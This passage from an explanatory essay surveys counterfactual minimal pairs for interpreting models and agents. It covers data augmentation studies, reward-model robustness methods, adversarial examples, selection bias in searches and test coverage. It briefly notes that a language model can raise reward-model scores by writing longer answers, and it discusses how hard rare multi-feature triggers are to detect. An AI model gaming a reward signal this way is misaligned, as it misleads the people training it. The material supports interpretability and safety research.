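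The agent did worse with dead cells, where a piece of either colour can't affect the result, and filled them in 25% of tests. This may not mean that it failed to recognise them, since a wasted move makes no difference in a game that is already decided. A test can show what an agent knows only if the agent has a reason to act on that knowledge.

In each connecting test, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent that only blocked such chains would pass. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this confound but did not run a counterfactual study. Such a study could use a matched board that keeps the bridge and the opponent's move into it but removes the threat of immediate defeat. If AlphaZero still completed the bridge, the threat would not be the whole explanation. If it played elsewhere, the result would be less clear, because removing the threat might also make another move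 better.

### Choosing the feature first or naming it afterwards

The linguist chooses a feature, builds a pair that varies it, and then looks at the model's response. A search finds a change in the response before anyone has named the feature.

When a linguist chooses the difference and predicts its effect before running the model, it is harder to fit the explanation to the result, and a pair that produces no change still counts as evidence. The linguist also knows which difference should remain, so they can match the pair on length, meaning and word frequency. But the test covers only features that somebody has thought of, which would probably have left out the names "max" and "min" in Gemma's case. Experts can also overlook rival explanations, as happened with the first-noun rule in BLiMP.

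A search can find causes that nobody suspected, and it looks for them in the agent under study. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing, which makes sense for a test meant to compare many models. But someone investigating a single agent wants to find that agent's quirks.

Search gives weaker control than writing pairs by hand. A search that minimises the number of changed words counts replacing "disturbing" with "boasting" as one edit, however much the two words differ in meaning and frequency. Engineers can build some control into the search, as Jenner and colleagues did in chess with their weak network, but they still have to decide what to control. If the search keeps only edits that change the agent's behaviour, engineers also can't learn from it how often the same kind of edit has no effect.

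A searched pair can be the starting point for a designed test. Suppose a search finds that a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are" but "The key to the drawer" with "is". The two phrases differ in both the noun and its number. To separate the effects of these changes, the tester adds versions with "cabinet" and "drawers" and writes down what each explanation predicts.

| Opening | If the noun's number matters | If the choice of noun matters |
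|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | are | are |
| The key to the drawer | is | is |
| The key to the drawers | are | is |
| The key to the cabinet | is | are |

Both explanations fit the first two rows, which the search found, so the tester needs the last two to decide between them. If grammatical number seems to matter, the tester can repeat the design with plural subjects, with other nouns of similar frequency and with invented nouns, and count every result, including those where the verb stays the same. The count should exclude the original pair, because the search selected it for its flip. Karvonen and colleagues' investigator did part of this when it renamed "max" and "min" separately, but it tested them in only one function.

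If the effect disappears with new nouns, the original flip may still be real, because the model may have learned something about cabinets in particular or about the whole phrase. The tester could keep the rest of the template fixed and search for other nouns that produce the flip, then compare those examples before naming the feature again.

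## Does training on counterfactual pairs make a model use the right feature?

Engineers can also train a model on counterfactual pairs. In counterfactual data augmentation, someone edits a copy of a training example so that its correct answer changes, then adds the copy to the training data with its new answer. Suppose most reviews of horror films in the training data are negative. A classifier could learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. If an editor adds a copy of every review with the opinion reversed but "horror" left in place, the word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews and no longer predicts either.

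We can check an interpretation by training on counterfactual pairs. If a pair isolates the feature that a model relies on, training on many similar pairs should change how much the model relies on it.

### Rewriting film reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to reverse the opinion in 2,440 film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives or ratings, and one changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

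The researchers trained several classifiers on the original reviews, the edited ones, or both. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a simpler classifier that adds up a weight for each word.

| Training reviews | Word weights, original reviews | Word weights, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
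| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The simple classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. It had large weights on words such as "romantic" and "horror", which the editors had no reason to change. These words lost their influence when the classifier was trained on both kinds of review. Some of the failures may have another cause, since a classifier that adds up word weights can't detect sarcasm or account for the effect of "supposed to be".

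High accuracy on edited reviews is weak evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise opinions, because the same group of workers wrote the edits for training and testing, and BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources is a better test. Training BERT on both original and edited reviews, rather than on 3,400 originals, raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Accuracy rose in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of classifier and these three sources.

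### Ordinary examples can work just as well

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes a second sentence true or false, or leaves it open. The results for this task are less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained one version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 8,300 original and edited examples, and another on 8,300 ordinary examples from the same source. The two versions did about equally well on sentences from other kinds of text. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals they came from did help, but so would adding other examples.

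Minimal edits repeat most of the original wording, so they add less variety than new sentences do. The augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Huang and colleagues also tested the models on examples with "and false is not true" added to the second sentence, which doesn't change the correct answer. The model trained with edits did worse than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals. In the original data, negative words such as "not" often appear in sentences whose correct answer is "false", and the researchers suspected the edits had strengthened this association.

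Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that counterfactual edits had created a new shortcut for the model to learn. An editor who needs to make a sentence false can insert "not", so the model can learn to treat negative words as a sign that a sentence is false. On sentences that contained a negative word but were not false, training with the edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

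### When editors change only one of two valid features

Joshi and He argue that the main problem is a lack of variety in the edits. In their example, the first sentence describes a woman's two children eating a pizza, and the second says the two children are eating something. To make the second sentence false, an editor could change "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, a model can learn to check only verbs and will wrongly accept "The three children are eating something".

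The model might have learned from ordinary examples to check numbers, and the edits can prevent this. To see why, suppose we give each film review three scores, for its adjectives, its account of the plot and its genre. The adjectives and the plot account both express the reviewer's opinion, while genre matches it only by coincidence. In the original data, each score averages +1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The editors reverse the adjectives and the label but leave the plot account and genre unchanged.

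| Reviews | Label | Adjectives | Plot account | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original positive | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited copies | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Original negative | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edited copies | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The adjectives still match the label in every row. The plot account and the genre now average zero among both positive and negative reviews, so neither predicts the label. The data don't show that one is a valid feature and the other a coincidence. A linear model, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, will ignore both.

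We can then test the model on reviews where genre is unrelated to opinion.

| Training data | Weight on adjectives | Weight on plot account | Weight on genre | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 88% |
| Adjectives edited | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Adjectives and plot account edited | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 92% |

Editing only the adjectives stops the model from using genre, as intended, but it also makes the model ignore the plot account, which lowers accuracy more than ignoring genre raises it. If genre were more misleading, averaging +2 and −2 in the original data, the model trained on the originals would score only 79%, and training on even the incomplete edits would be an improvement.

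Joshi and He found the same kind of neglect in RoBERTa. They trained one model on 700 originals and 700 copies that editors had changed only by inserting words, and compared it with one trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The model trained on pairs was more accurate on new examples with inserted words (79.3% versus 74.9%). But it was less accurate where editors had replaced words (67.8% versus 75.2%) and where they had added or removed a negation (55.0% versus 69.3%).

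In a question-answering task, training on examples with replaced words also improved accuracy on every other type of edit tested. In natural language inference, including more types of edit in a training set of the same size helped the model handle text from other sources.

The best edits for training may also differ from the best edits for diagnosis. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) tested language-model edits that could change more of a review than necessary. It reports that, on most unfamiliar sources, classifiers trained with these edits were more accurate than classifiers trained with the edits that Kaushik and colleagues' workers wrote by hand. The extra changes add variety to the training data, though they would be confounds in a diagnostic pair.

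### Recombining scenes for agents

An agent that acts in a physical scene may be able to get new training examples from recombinations of old ones. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, a method that recombines transitions, which are records of a state, an action and the next state. If two parts of a scene don't affect each other during a transition, CoDA can take each part from a different episode.

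For two parts with states s₁ and s₂ and actions a₁ and a₂, the condition is

P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × P(s₂′ | s₂, a₂),

where s₁′ and s₂′ are the next states. Each part's next state must depend only on its own present state and action. This doesn't have to be true all the time. Two billiard balls affect each other when they collide, but they move independently while they are far apart.

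CoDA checks that the parts were independent in both original transitions, swaps one part, and then checks that the parts are still independent in the new combination. This last check is needed because a ball from one episode might collide with a ball from another. The same physical rules must also apply in both episodes, so a robot's movement across an icy floor can't be combined with a dry floor. With n recorded transitions and m independent parts, there are up to nᵐ combinations, so 1,000 transitions with two parts give up to a million.

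Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA in a version of Pong, treating the two paddles and the ball as separate parts. The agents learned only from recorded play. The table shows how often they succeeded after training on the recordings alone, on the recordings plus transitions from a learned simulator, or on the recordings plus three recombined transitions for every real one.

| Recorded transitions | Recordings only | With simulator | With CoDA |
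|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 40.9% |
| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 64.4% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 82.7% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 87.8% |

In two other tasks, where a robot pushed or slid objects, CoDA roughly halved the experience the agent needed. For these tasks, the researchers treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 centimetres apart.

These experiments measured how well agents learned, not which features they used, but recombination could help with a problem like the corridor. Suppose the training corridors have different lengths and the coin always lies beside the right-hand wall. Combining the coin from a short corridor with the wall from a long one puts the coin in the middle, so the agent can learn that the reward comes from the coin rather than the wall. If all the corridors were the same length, recombination couldn't separate the coin from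 the wall.

The new transitions also need correct rewards. For Pong, Pitis and colleagues used the recordings to train a network to predict rewards. A network trained on the original corridors could learn that reaching the wall brings the reward, and an agent trained on its predictions would then learn the same mistake.

### Automating the edits

Edits are hard to write by hand for many datasets, so researchers have increasingly used language models to write them (*CoBA*, 2025). *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also automates the search for misleading cues. A language model reads training examples without their answers and suggests possible cues, each written as a short computer test. The method keeps the cues that predict an answer in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits out each cue while trying to keep the correct answer the same. If the classifier becomes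 less likely to give the answer associated with the cue, the method counts the cue as one the classifier was using.

For natural language inference, the method found ten cues, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. One cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. It was strongly associated with the answer "false", but neither classifier relied on it. A correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to show what a model has learned.

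Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the classifiers to rely less on the cues they had been using, without adding the edited examples. Their most successful method for this task paired each classifier with a small model that was given only the cues, and changed how much each training example counted. They tested the result on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. We would expect these gains if the edits had correctly identified shortcuts that the classifiers were using.

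For film reviews, the same test found that BERT used none of 13 cues based on sentiment words. Retraining against such cues left its accuracy almost unchanged. But BERT may still use sentiment words, because each edit had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, and other words in the review could still reveal that opinion.

Other methods search for counterfactuals during training. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient descent to change training inputs until the model assigns them to another class, and penalizes the model if the changed inputs don't resemble real members of that class. Engineers can also mark a feature, such as a loan applicant's age, as unchangeable, which makes the model rely on it less than on other features. The counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible, and when some features were unchangeable, the changes needed to get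 a different decision became 19% smaller on average. However, age may help to predict repayment even though applicants can't change it, so the "right" features depend partly on what the engineers want the model to use.

Training with counterfactuals can also help without targeting any particular feature. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability through Explainability*, train a model so that each example stays some distance from the nearest input that would change the model's answer. This reduces overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

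### Edited answers for reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, usually by estimating the probability that answer A is better than answer B as

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If people often prefer longer answers in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. The language model can then get higher scores by writing more.

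In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as accuracy and relevance, and then rewrite answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. They train a reward model on pairs of original and rewritten answers so that it learns that each quality matters. But making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could still learn to reward length.

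To prevent this, the researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model learns not to prefer one for its length. The results suggest that the training also helps when answers are on topic, even though the model could have learned to ignore length only when both are off topic. A reward model based on Gemma-2-9B chose the better answer 87.8% of the time on a standard benchmark, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training. It was also less affected by rewording and irrelevant additions. Every version trained with ties did better than the version trained only on edits to the listed qualities.

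Another way to control length is to do so when writing the edits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives instructions for making an answer vaguer or more precise, and asks for the precise version to be about as long as the vague one.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use edited answers only to decide how much weight to give each training example. They change surface features of the preferred answer, such as formatting, wordiness or tone, while trying to preserve its content, and measure how much its lead in score over the rejected answer changes. If the lead falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the example's sensitivity is 0.6 and its weight is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Sensitivity is higher still if the edited answer scores below the rejected one, but the weight never falls below 0.1.

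On the hardest part of one benchmark, this raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Qwen3-4B from 41.3% to 50.0%. But when the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5%. The reward model had not yet learned its shortcuts, so the measurements didn't show which examples would later encourage them. The result from a pair can therefore be accurate at one stage of training but no longer apply later.

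### Working back to the original cause

Suppose engineers retrain the corridor agent with the coin at either end, and it now goes to the coin. The retraining would correct the agent whether it had learned to go to the wall or to always step right, so the result doesn't show which it had learned. To find out, the engineers need to keep a copy of the original agent and test it.

An improvement may also come from more varied examples or less overfitting. To check whether it comes from relying less on the suspected feature, engineers could train one copy of the model on edits designed to reduce that reliance and another on the same number of unrelated edits. They would then test the original and both copies on new pairs that vary the feature. If the original model's behaviour changes with the feature, and only the first copy becomes less sensitive to it, that is evidence that reduced reliance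 contributed to the improvement, though there may be other causes. Karvonen and colleagues' training on counterfactual pairs can't be used to test this, because it taught models to predict their own behaviour, not to use different features.

If a model doesn't improve, the original explanation may still be correct. In the example with three review scores, the original model does use adjectives, and editing them changes its answers. Its accuracy falls after training because it has also learned to ignore the account of the plot.

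## When does a pair point to the wrong feature?

People can name the wrong feature after a flip because the edit changed more than they intended, or because it made the state so strange that the agent reacted to the strangeness. Sometimes the edit had no effect, and the search only picked out a difference that arose by chance among many results.

### Edits that change several things at once

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a reward model gives higher scores to text with a positive tone. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative texts is unreliable, because the negative ones may also contain more typos. Comparing each text with a version that a language model has rewritten to reverse only the tone can also mislead. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, regardless of its instructions. The engineer would then attribute to tone a difference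 in scores that is partly due to spelling.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting each text twice. The first rewrite reverses the attribute they want to test, and the second restores it. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original's score. Both rewrites have had their spelling corrected, so the effect of the correction should cancel. If R is the score, y is a text with the attribute, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) are rewrites without it and with it, the estimated effect is

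R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

averaged over many texts. For a text that lacks the attribute, they add it first and then remove it.

The researchers tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, so the true effect of beginning with a vowel should be about zero. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the vowel an effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Across all the reviews, adding more typos made the single-rewrite estimate less accurate, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

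For real reward models, plain averages gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for tone. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may come mainly from measuring it with plain averages.

The side effects cancel only if they are similar in both directions. An instruction to make an answer more helpful may also make it longer, while the opposite instruction makes it shorter, and then the effect of length stays in the result. The method also gives an average over many texts, so it can't explain the score of any one text.

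The same idea could help with generated game screens, which differ from real ones in many small ways. A tester could have the generator redraw the scene twice, once with the ship on the left and once with it on the right, and compare the agent's actions on those two screens rather than on a real screen and a generated one.

The search can also penalise side effects. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first separate the factors that determine an image's correct label from those that only accompany it. They train a small classifier on the accompanying factors alone, and their search avoids edits that change this classifier's output. For a road sign, the search should change the writing on it but not its shape.

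The penalty gives people more sensible pictures, but it is the wrong control for finding out what an agent responds to. Qiao and colleagues accept that a model may rely on the accompanying factors. In the corridor, the wall only accompanies the reward, so the penalty would steer the search away from the edit that would show that an agent is going to the wall rather than the reward.

### Unfamiliar states

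An edit can also put the agent in a state unlike any it saw in training. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explains why this happens so easily with image classifiers. An image has so many pixels that the training images cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The classifier still has to assign every other input to one of a few classes, and it does so unreliably. Training images from different classes are usually far apart, so a search for a nearby input that the classifier puts in a different class will probably find one unlike anything in training. An agent that reads a screen also receives many pixels and chooses among few actions, so the argument should apply to it too.

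The usual remedy, searching only among realistic states, doesn't help in the corridor, where any state that separates the coin from the wall is new to the agent.

The tester has to accept some unfamiliarity and control for it with a sham edit, which makes the state unfamiliar without changing the suspected feature. This control can help distinguish an agent that goes to the coin from one that steps right in familiar corridors and left in unfamiliar ones.

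| State | "Goes to the coin" | "Steps left if the corridor looks unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end, as in training | right | right |
| Coin at the left end | left | left |
| Coin at the right end, walls painted with stripes | right | left |

Only the sham edit in the last row separates the two agents. Moving the coin in other corridors might not separate them, because a coin on the left would look unfamiliar in every corridor. One sham edit may not be enough, since stripes could be less unfamiliar to the network than a misplaced coin, and there is no agreed measure of unfamiliarity. If the agent still steps to the right after each of several different sham edits, unfamiliarity becomes a much less likely explanation for the flip.

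### Are adversarial examples a different kind of thing?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In one case, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. A search for the smallest edit that changes a model's output can produce an adversarial example or a useful explanation, and researchers disagree about whether the two are fundamentally different.

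Some results emphasise how close counterfactual explanations are to adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, count any input within a fixed distance of the original as adversarial if it changes the output. They prove that such an input exists exactly when some set of features can change the output within that distance, so they can use tools built for finding adversarial examples to find explanations.

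Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example a counterfactual by a different name, but thought it differed in that the usual distance measures favour tiny changes to many pixels and the altered images do not come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both points in *Semantics and explanation* (2020). Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier, so even a small, visible edit in one place can explain nothing. Some adversarial images also work after being printed and photographed, so they are possible in the ordinary sense. Browne and Swift argue that the difference is in what the inputs mean. "Your income was too low" explains a refused loan because people understand income, but a list of pixel values means nothing to them.

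Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition in two ways. First, an adversarial example must be a mistake. A perfect classifier would have none, but we could still find the smallest change to an image that switches the classifier's output from "3" to "9". Second, a counterfactual must be the closest input that changes the output, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. An edit that is larger than necessary can mislead people. For example, if the edit to a loan applicant's record also changes "female" to "male", gender will look like a cause even if it has no effect on the decision.

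Unlike Freiesleben, Altmeyer and colleagues treat an altered input as adversarial if the change is imperceptible. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) likewise argues that a change can explain something to people only if they can perceive it.

Neither distinction separates the pairs that show what an agent responds to from those that don't. Suppose an engineer moves the wall to the left end of the corridor and leaves the coin on the right. An agent that goes to the wall steps left, away from its reward. This is a mistake, so if the edit counts as small, the altered state is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition. But the engineer needs this pair, because it shows that the agent is following the wall rather than the coin. A change that people can't see may be informative too. Freiesleben describes Ilyas and colleagues' view that adversarial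 examples exploit patterns that people don't use but that do predict the answer in the training data. If that is right, a change that looks like noise to people but flips the model's output may be an accurate clue to what the model learned.

A more useful test is to add the same pattern of pixels to other screens and compare its effect with that of random patterns of equal size. If only the original pattern keeps changing the agent's action, the agent responds to it, even if nobody can say what it is. A pattern that changes the action on only one screen is weak evidence about the policy as a whole.

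Engineers who want a change that people can recognise need a better distance measure. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out that restricting the search to realistic images isn't enough, because adversarial examples exist among those too. They measure distance using the internal activations of existing vision networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which tend to respond to the differences that people notice. Their search builds a path of generated images from the original to a real example of the target class and shortens the path under this measure. It then moves the end of the path closer to the original while keeping it in the target class.

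Zaher and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three sets of images. For diagnosis, though, their method has the same weakness as Qiao and colleagues' penalty. If an agent relies on something people overlook, such as brightness in one colour channel, a search that uses a distance based on human perception is less likely to find it.

### One edit, several descriptions

Even a clean edit that really affects the agent's behavior can be described in more than one way. When an engineer moves the coin from the right end of the corridor to the left, the coin also moves away from the wall and into the other half of the corridor. An agent that changes direction could be responding to any of these changes.

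The engineer can tell the descriptions apart with edits that keep one true and make another false. The agent starts in the middle unless the table gives a different starting position.

| State | "Goes to the coin" | "Steps right if the coin is beside the wall, otherwise left" | "Steps right if the coin is in the right half, otherwise left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end | right | right | right |
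| Coin at the left end | left | left | left |
| Coin in the right half, two squares from the wall | right | left | right |
| Same coin, but the agent starts between it and the wall | left | left | right |

The first two rows are the original pair, and all three rules fit it. The third row separates the rule about the wall from the other two, and the fourth does the same for the rule about the right half. Both new states keep the coin but change where things are, so the engineer still has to check that the agent isn't reacting to an unfamiliar layout.

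With text, the instruction for an edit can be ambiguous. Reber and colleagues note that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" call for different changes. Some texts also lack the attribute being edited. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reverse the tone of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse it again, the final question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A change in score here might be caused by the odd wording.

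Knowing the result can also influence how people describe an edit. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by having a language model describe each edit without seeing its effect. About 90% of the claims hold up when another agent repeats the edit from this description. A failure suggests that the description left out something that mattered, or that the behaviour was already unstable. The researchers mention unstable cases in which almost any small change to a prompt may change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna.

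### Edits that matter only in company

Suppose an agent follows the coin only when the floor of the corridor is bright. The table shows how often it steps left.

| Floor | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | Effect of moving the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 5% | 90% | 85 points |
| Dark | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

If the search starts with a bright floor and the coin on the right, moving the coin flips the action. Darkening the floor instead changes nothing, so the tester may wrongly conclude that the floor is irrelevant. If the search starts with a dark floor and the coin on the right, moving the coin or brightening the floor has little effect alone, but doing both raises the rate of the action from 5% to 90%. This differs from overdetermination, where either cause alone is enough.

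The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects, 85 − 5 = 80 points. To measure it, the tester needs all four rates, each of which adds chance error. With 30 runs per state, the standard error can be as large as 18 points, compared with 13 for a single difference. Testing every combination of ten features with two values each would take 30,720 runs, 30 for each of the 1,024 states. Testing the features two at a time needs only 45 tables like this one, though it could miss an effect that requires three features together.

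Interactions also affect the double-rewrite method. Reber and colleagues prove that it gives the right average effect if the side effects of rewriting change the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute. Suppose a reward model takes two points off for a negative tone, but only in text without typing errors. If every text in a collection had typing errors, the true effect of tone in that collection would be zero. But the rewrites would correct the errors, so the method would report an effect of two points, which is accurate only for text without errors.

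### The luckiest of a hundred edits

Suppose an agent steps left in 50% of runs, and a search tries 100 edits that have no effect on this rate. The search runs the agent 30 times from each edited state and returns the state with the highest rate of stepping left. That measured rate will be too high, because the search picked the state whose runs happened, by chance, to include the most steps left.

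To find out how much too high, we start with the standard error of a single rate, which is √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points. The errors are roughly normally distributed, so we also need to know how far the largest of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution lies above zero on average. This is

Eₘ = m ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ᵐ⁻¹ dz,

where φ(z) is the density of the distribution and Φ(z) is the probability that one draw falls below z. The integral adds up the possible values of the largest draw. Any of the m draws could be the largest, and the other m − 1 must then fall below it.

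If three options are all worth zero, someone who picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to overestimate it by 0.85 standard errors. The online article *Optimizer's curse* quotes this example from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who gave the problem its name. For 100 options the expected excess is about 2.51 standard errors. With a standard error of 9.1 points, that is 2.51 × 9.1 ≈ 23 points, so a search over 100 edits will typically report a rate of about 73% for an edit that does nothing. With 10 edits the excess would be 14 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 29.

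Running the chosen edit again corrects this. The search picked the edit because its chance error was high, but the errors in new runs don't depend on that choice. They average zero, so the expected rate in the new runs is 50%. The engineer should report only the new runs, because combining them with the first 30 would leave half the excess, about 11 points. Rerunning the original state is also worthwhile, because an unusually low rate there would make every edit look effective.

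If the engineer retests the ten best edits and reports the highest new rate, that rate was again chosen for being high, so the edit it came from needs another set of runs.

Fresh runs correct only for chance in the agent's behaviour. A search may also try many starting states and return the one where an edit works best. The flip will then happen again in that state, but it may be rare in others. This can happen even if the agent always acts the same way in a given state, so the engineer also has to try the edit in new states.

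### A protocol for checking a pair

At 30 runs per state, the following checks need about 900 runs, compared with 3,000 for the search through 100 edits. The engineer should choose the edits and starting states before seeing how the agent behaves in them.

1. **Fresh runs.** Run the original and altered states again, and discard the results from the search. If the difference disappears, there is nothing to explain.
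2. **Sham edits of equal size.** Make about five edits that change the original state as much as the real one did but leave the suspected feature alone. For text, this could mean rewording other sentences. If these edits also change the action, the agent may be reacting to strangeness or to the editing itself.
3. **The reverse edit.** Find a different state that already has the altered value of the feature, and change it to the original value. The behaviour should move the other way. Damage from editing would tend to push it the same way both times. The two effects needn't be equal, since Reber and colleagues found that adding an attribute and removing it can change a score by different amounts.
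4. **A second edit of the same feature.** Change the feature by another route, such as moving the agent to the other side of the coin instead of moving the coin. If only the first edit works, the engineer has probably named the wrong feature.
5. **New starting states.** Repeat the original edit in ten states that the search did not choose, varying other features such as the floor. Report the result for every state, including those where the action stays the same. If the edit works in only some of them, compare those with the rest to see what else the agent needs.

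## How much of an agent's behaviour can a set of pairs cover?

A pair that passes all these checks shows that a feature affects the agent's action in the tested states. It gives no information about unedited features or untested situations. Coverage is how much of an agent's possible behaviour a set of pairs has tested, and it can be very low even when the set is large and every pair is valid.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration applies to programs whose failure could be catastrophic. Testers must show that each condition in each of the program's decisions can independently affect the outcome, which in effect takes at least one minimal pair per condition. They can read the list of conditions from the source code, but a neural network has no such list.

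### Counting the pairs

Suppose an engineer describes an agent's situations with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a lamp is lit. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. Each state has 20 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one feature, and each pair contains two states, so there are 20 × 2²⁰ / 2 = 10,485,760 one-feature pairs.

Because the pairs share states, running the agent once in every state gives the result of every pair. At a millisecond per run, this takes about 17 minutes. A language model that needs 30 runs per state, at one second each, would take about a year.

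A search that can't try everything will miss some behaviours, and how many it misses depends on how many features have to occur together. Suppose the agent does something only when k particular features are all present. A one-feature edit changes this in two kinds of state. If all k features are present, removing any of them stops the behaviour. If exactly k − 1 are present, adding the missing one starts it. When each feature is present in half of all states, independently of the others, the share of states with a one-feature flip is

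1/2ᵏ + k/2ᵏ = (k + 1)/2ᵏ.

The last column below gives the number of runs needed if the engineer picks random starting states, tries all 20 edits on each, and stops at the first flip. These figures apply to an agent that always acts the same way in a given state.

| Features needed together | States with a one-feature flip | Starting states needed, on average | Runs needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
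| 1 | 100% | 1 | 21 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 42 |
| 5 | 19% | 5 | 112 |
| 10 | 1% | 93 | 1,955 |
| 20 | 0.002% | 49,932 | 1,048,576 |

These figures are optimistic for rare triggers, whose features may also be rare. If each feature is present in only 10% of states, changing one feature can switch a three-feature trigger on or off in 2.8% of states, and a ten-feature trigger in about one state in 110 million.

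A rare trigger is hard to discover, but it is easy to analyse once someone has seen the behaviour. The search can then start from the state where the behaviour occurred, and 20 single edits will identify every feature the trigger requires, whether there are three or ten. One recorded incident can therefore be more useful than thousands of random starting states.

### What a search never tries

The calculation assumes that the engineer has listed the right 20 features. If the agent responds to a feature that isn't on the list, no number of runs will reveal it. The permitted edits also limit what a search can find. The chess searches that changed one piece at a time could not have shown that two pieces were each enough to support a move.

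The choice of starting states also leaves gaps. Karvonen and colleagues used only prompts of 400 to 8,000 characters, because shorter ones tended to produce generic behaviour and longer ones took more resources to investigate. In the main experiments, they also switched off the models' written reasoning and cut off responses at 500 tokens. These limits are sensible, but they leave long conversations and long answers untested.

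Some behaviours are filtered out before anyone edits a prompt. The investigator model rated how unexpected each behaviour was from 1 to 5, and pursued only those that scored at least 3. When it had only written instructions, it kept choosing dull and repetitive cases, so the researchers gave it 185 examples as a guide. Its findings therefore depend partly on what the researchers considered odd. It could miss a model that slightly favoured one company's products, because every response might look normal.

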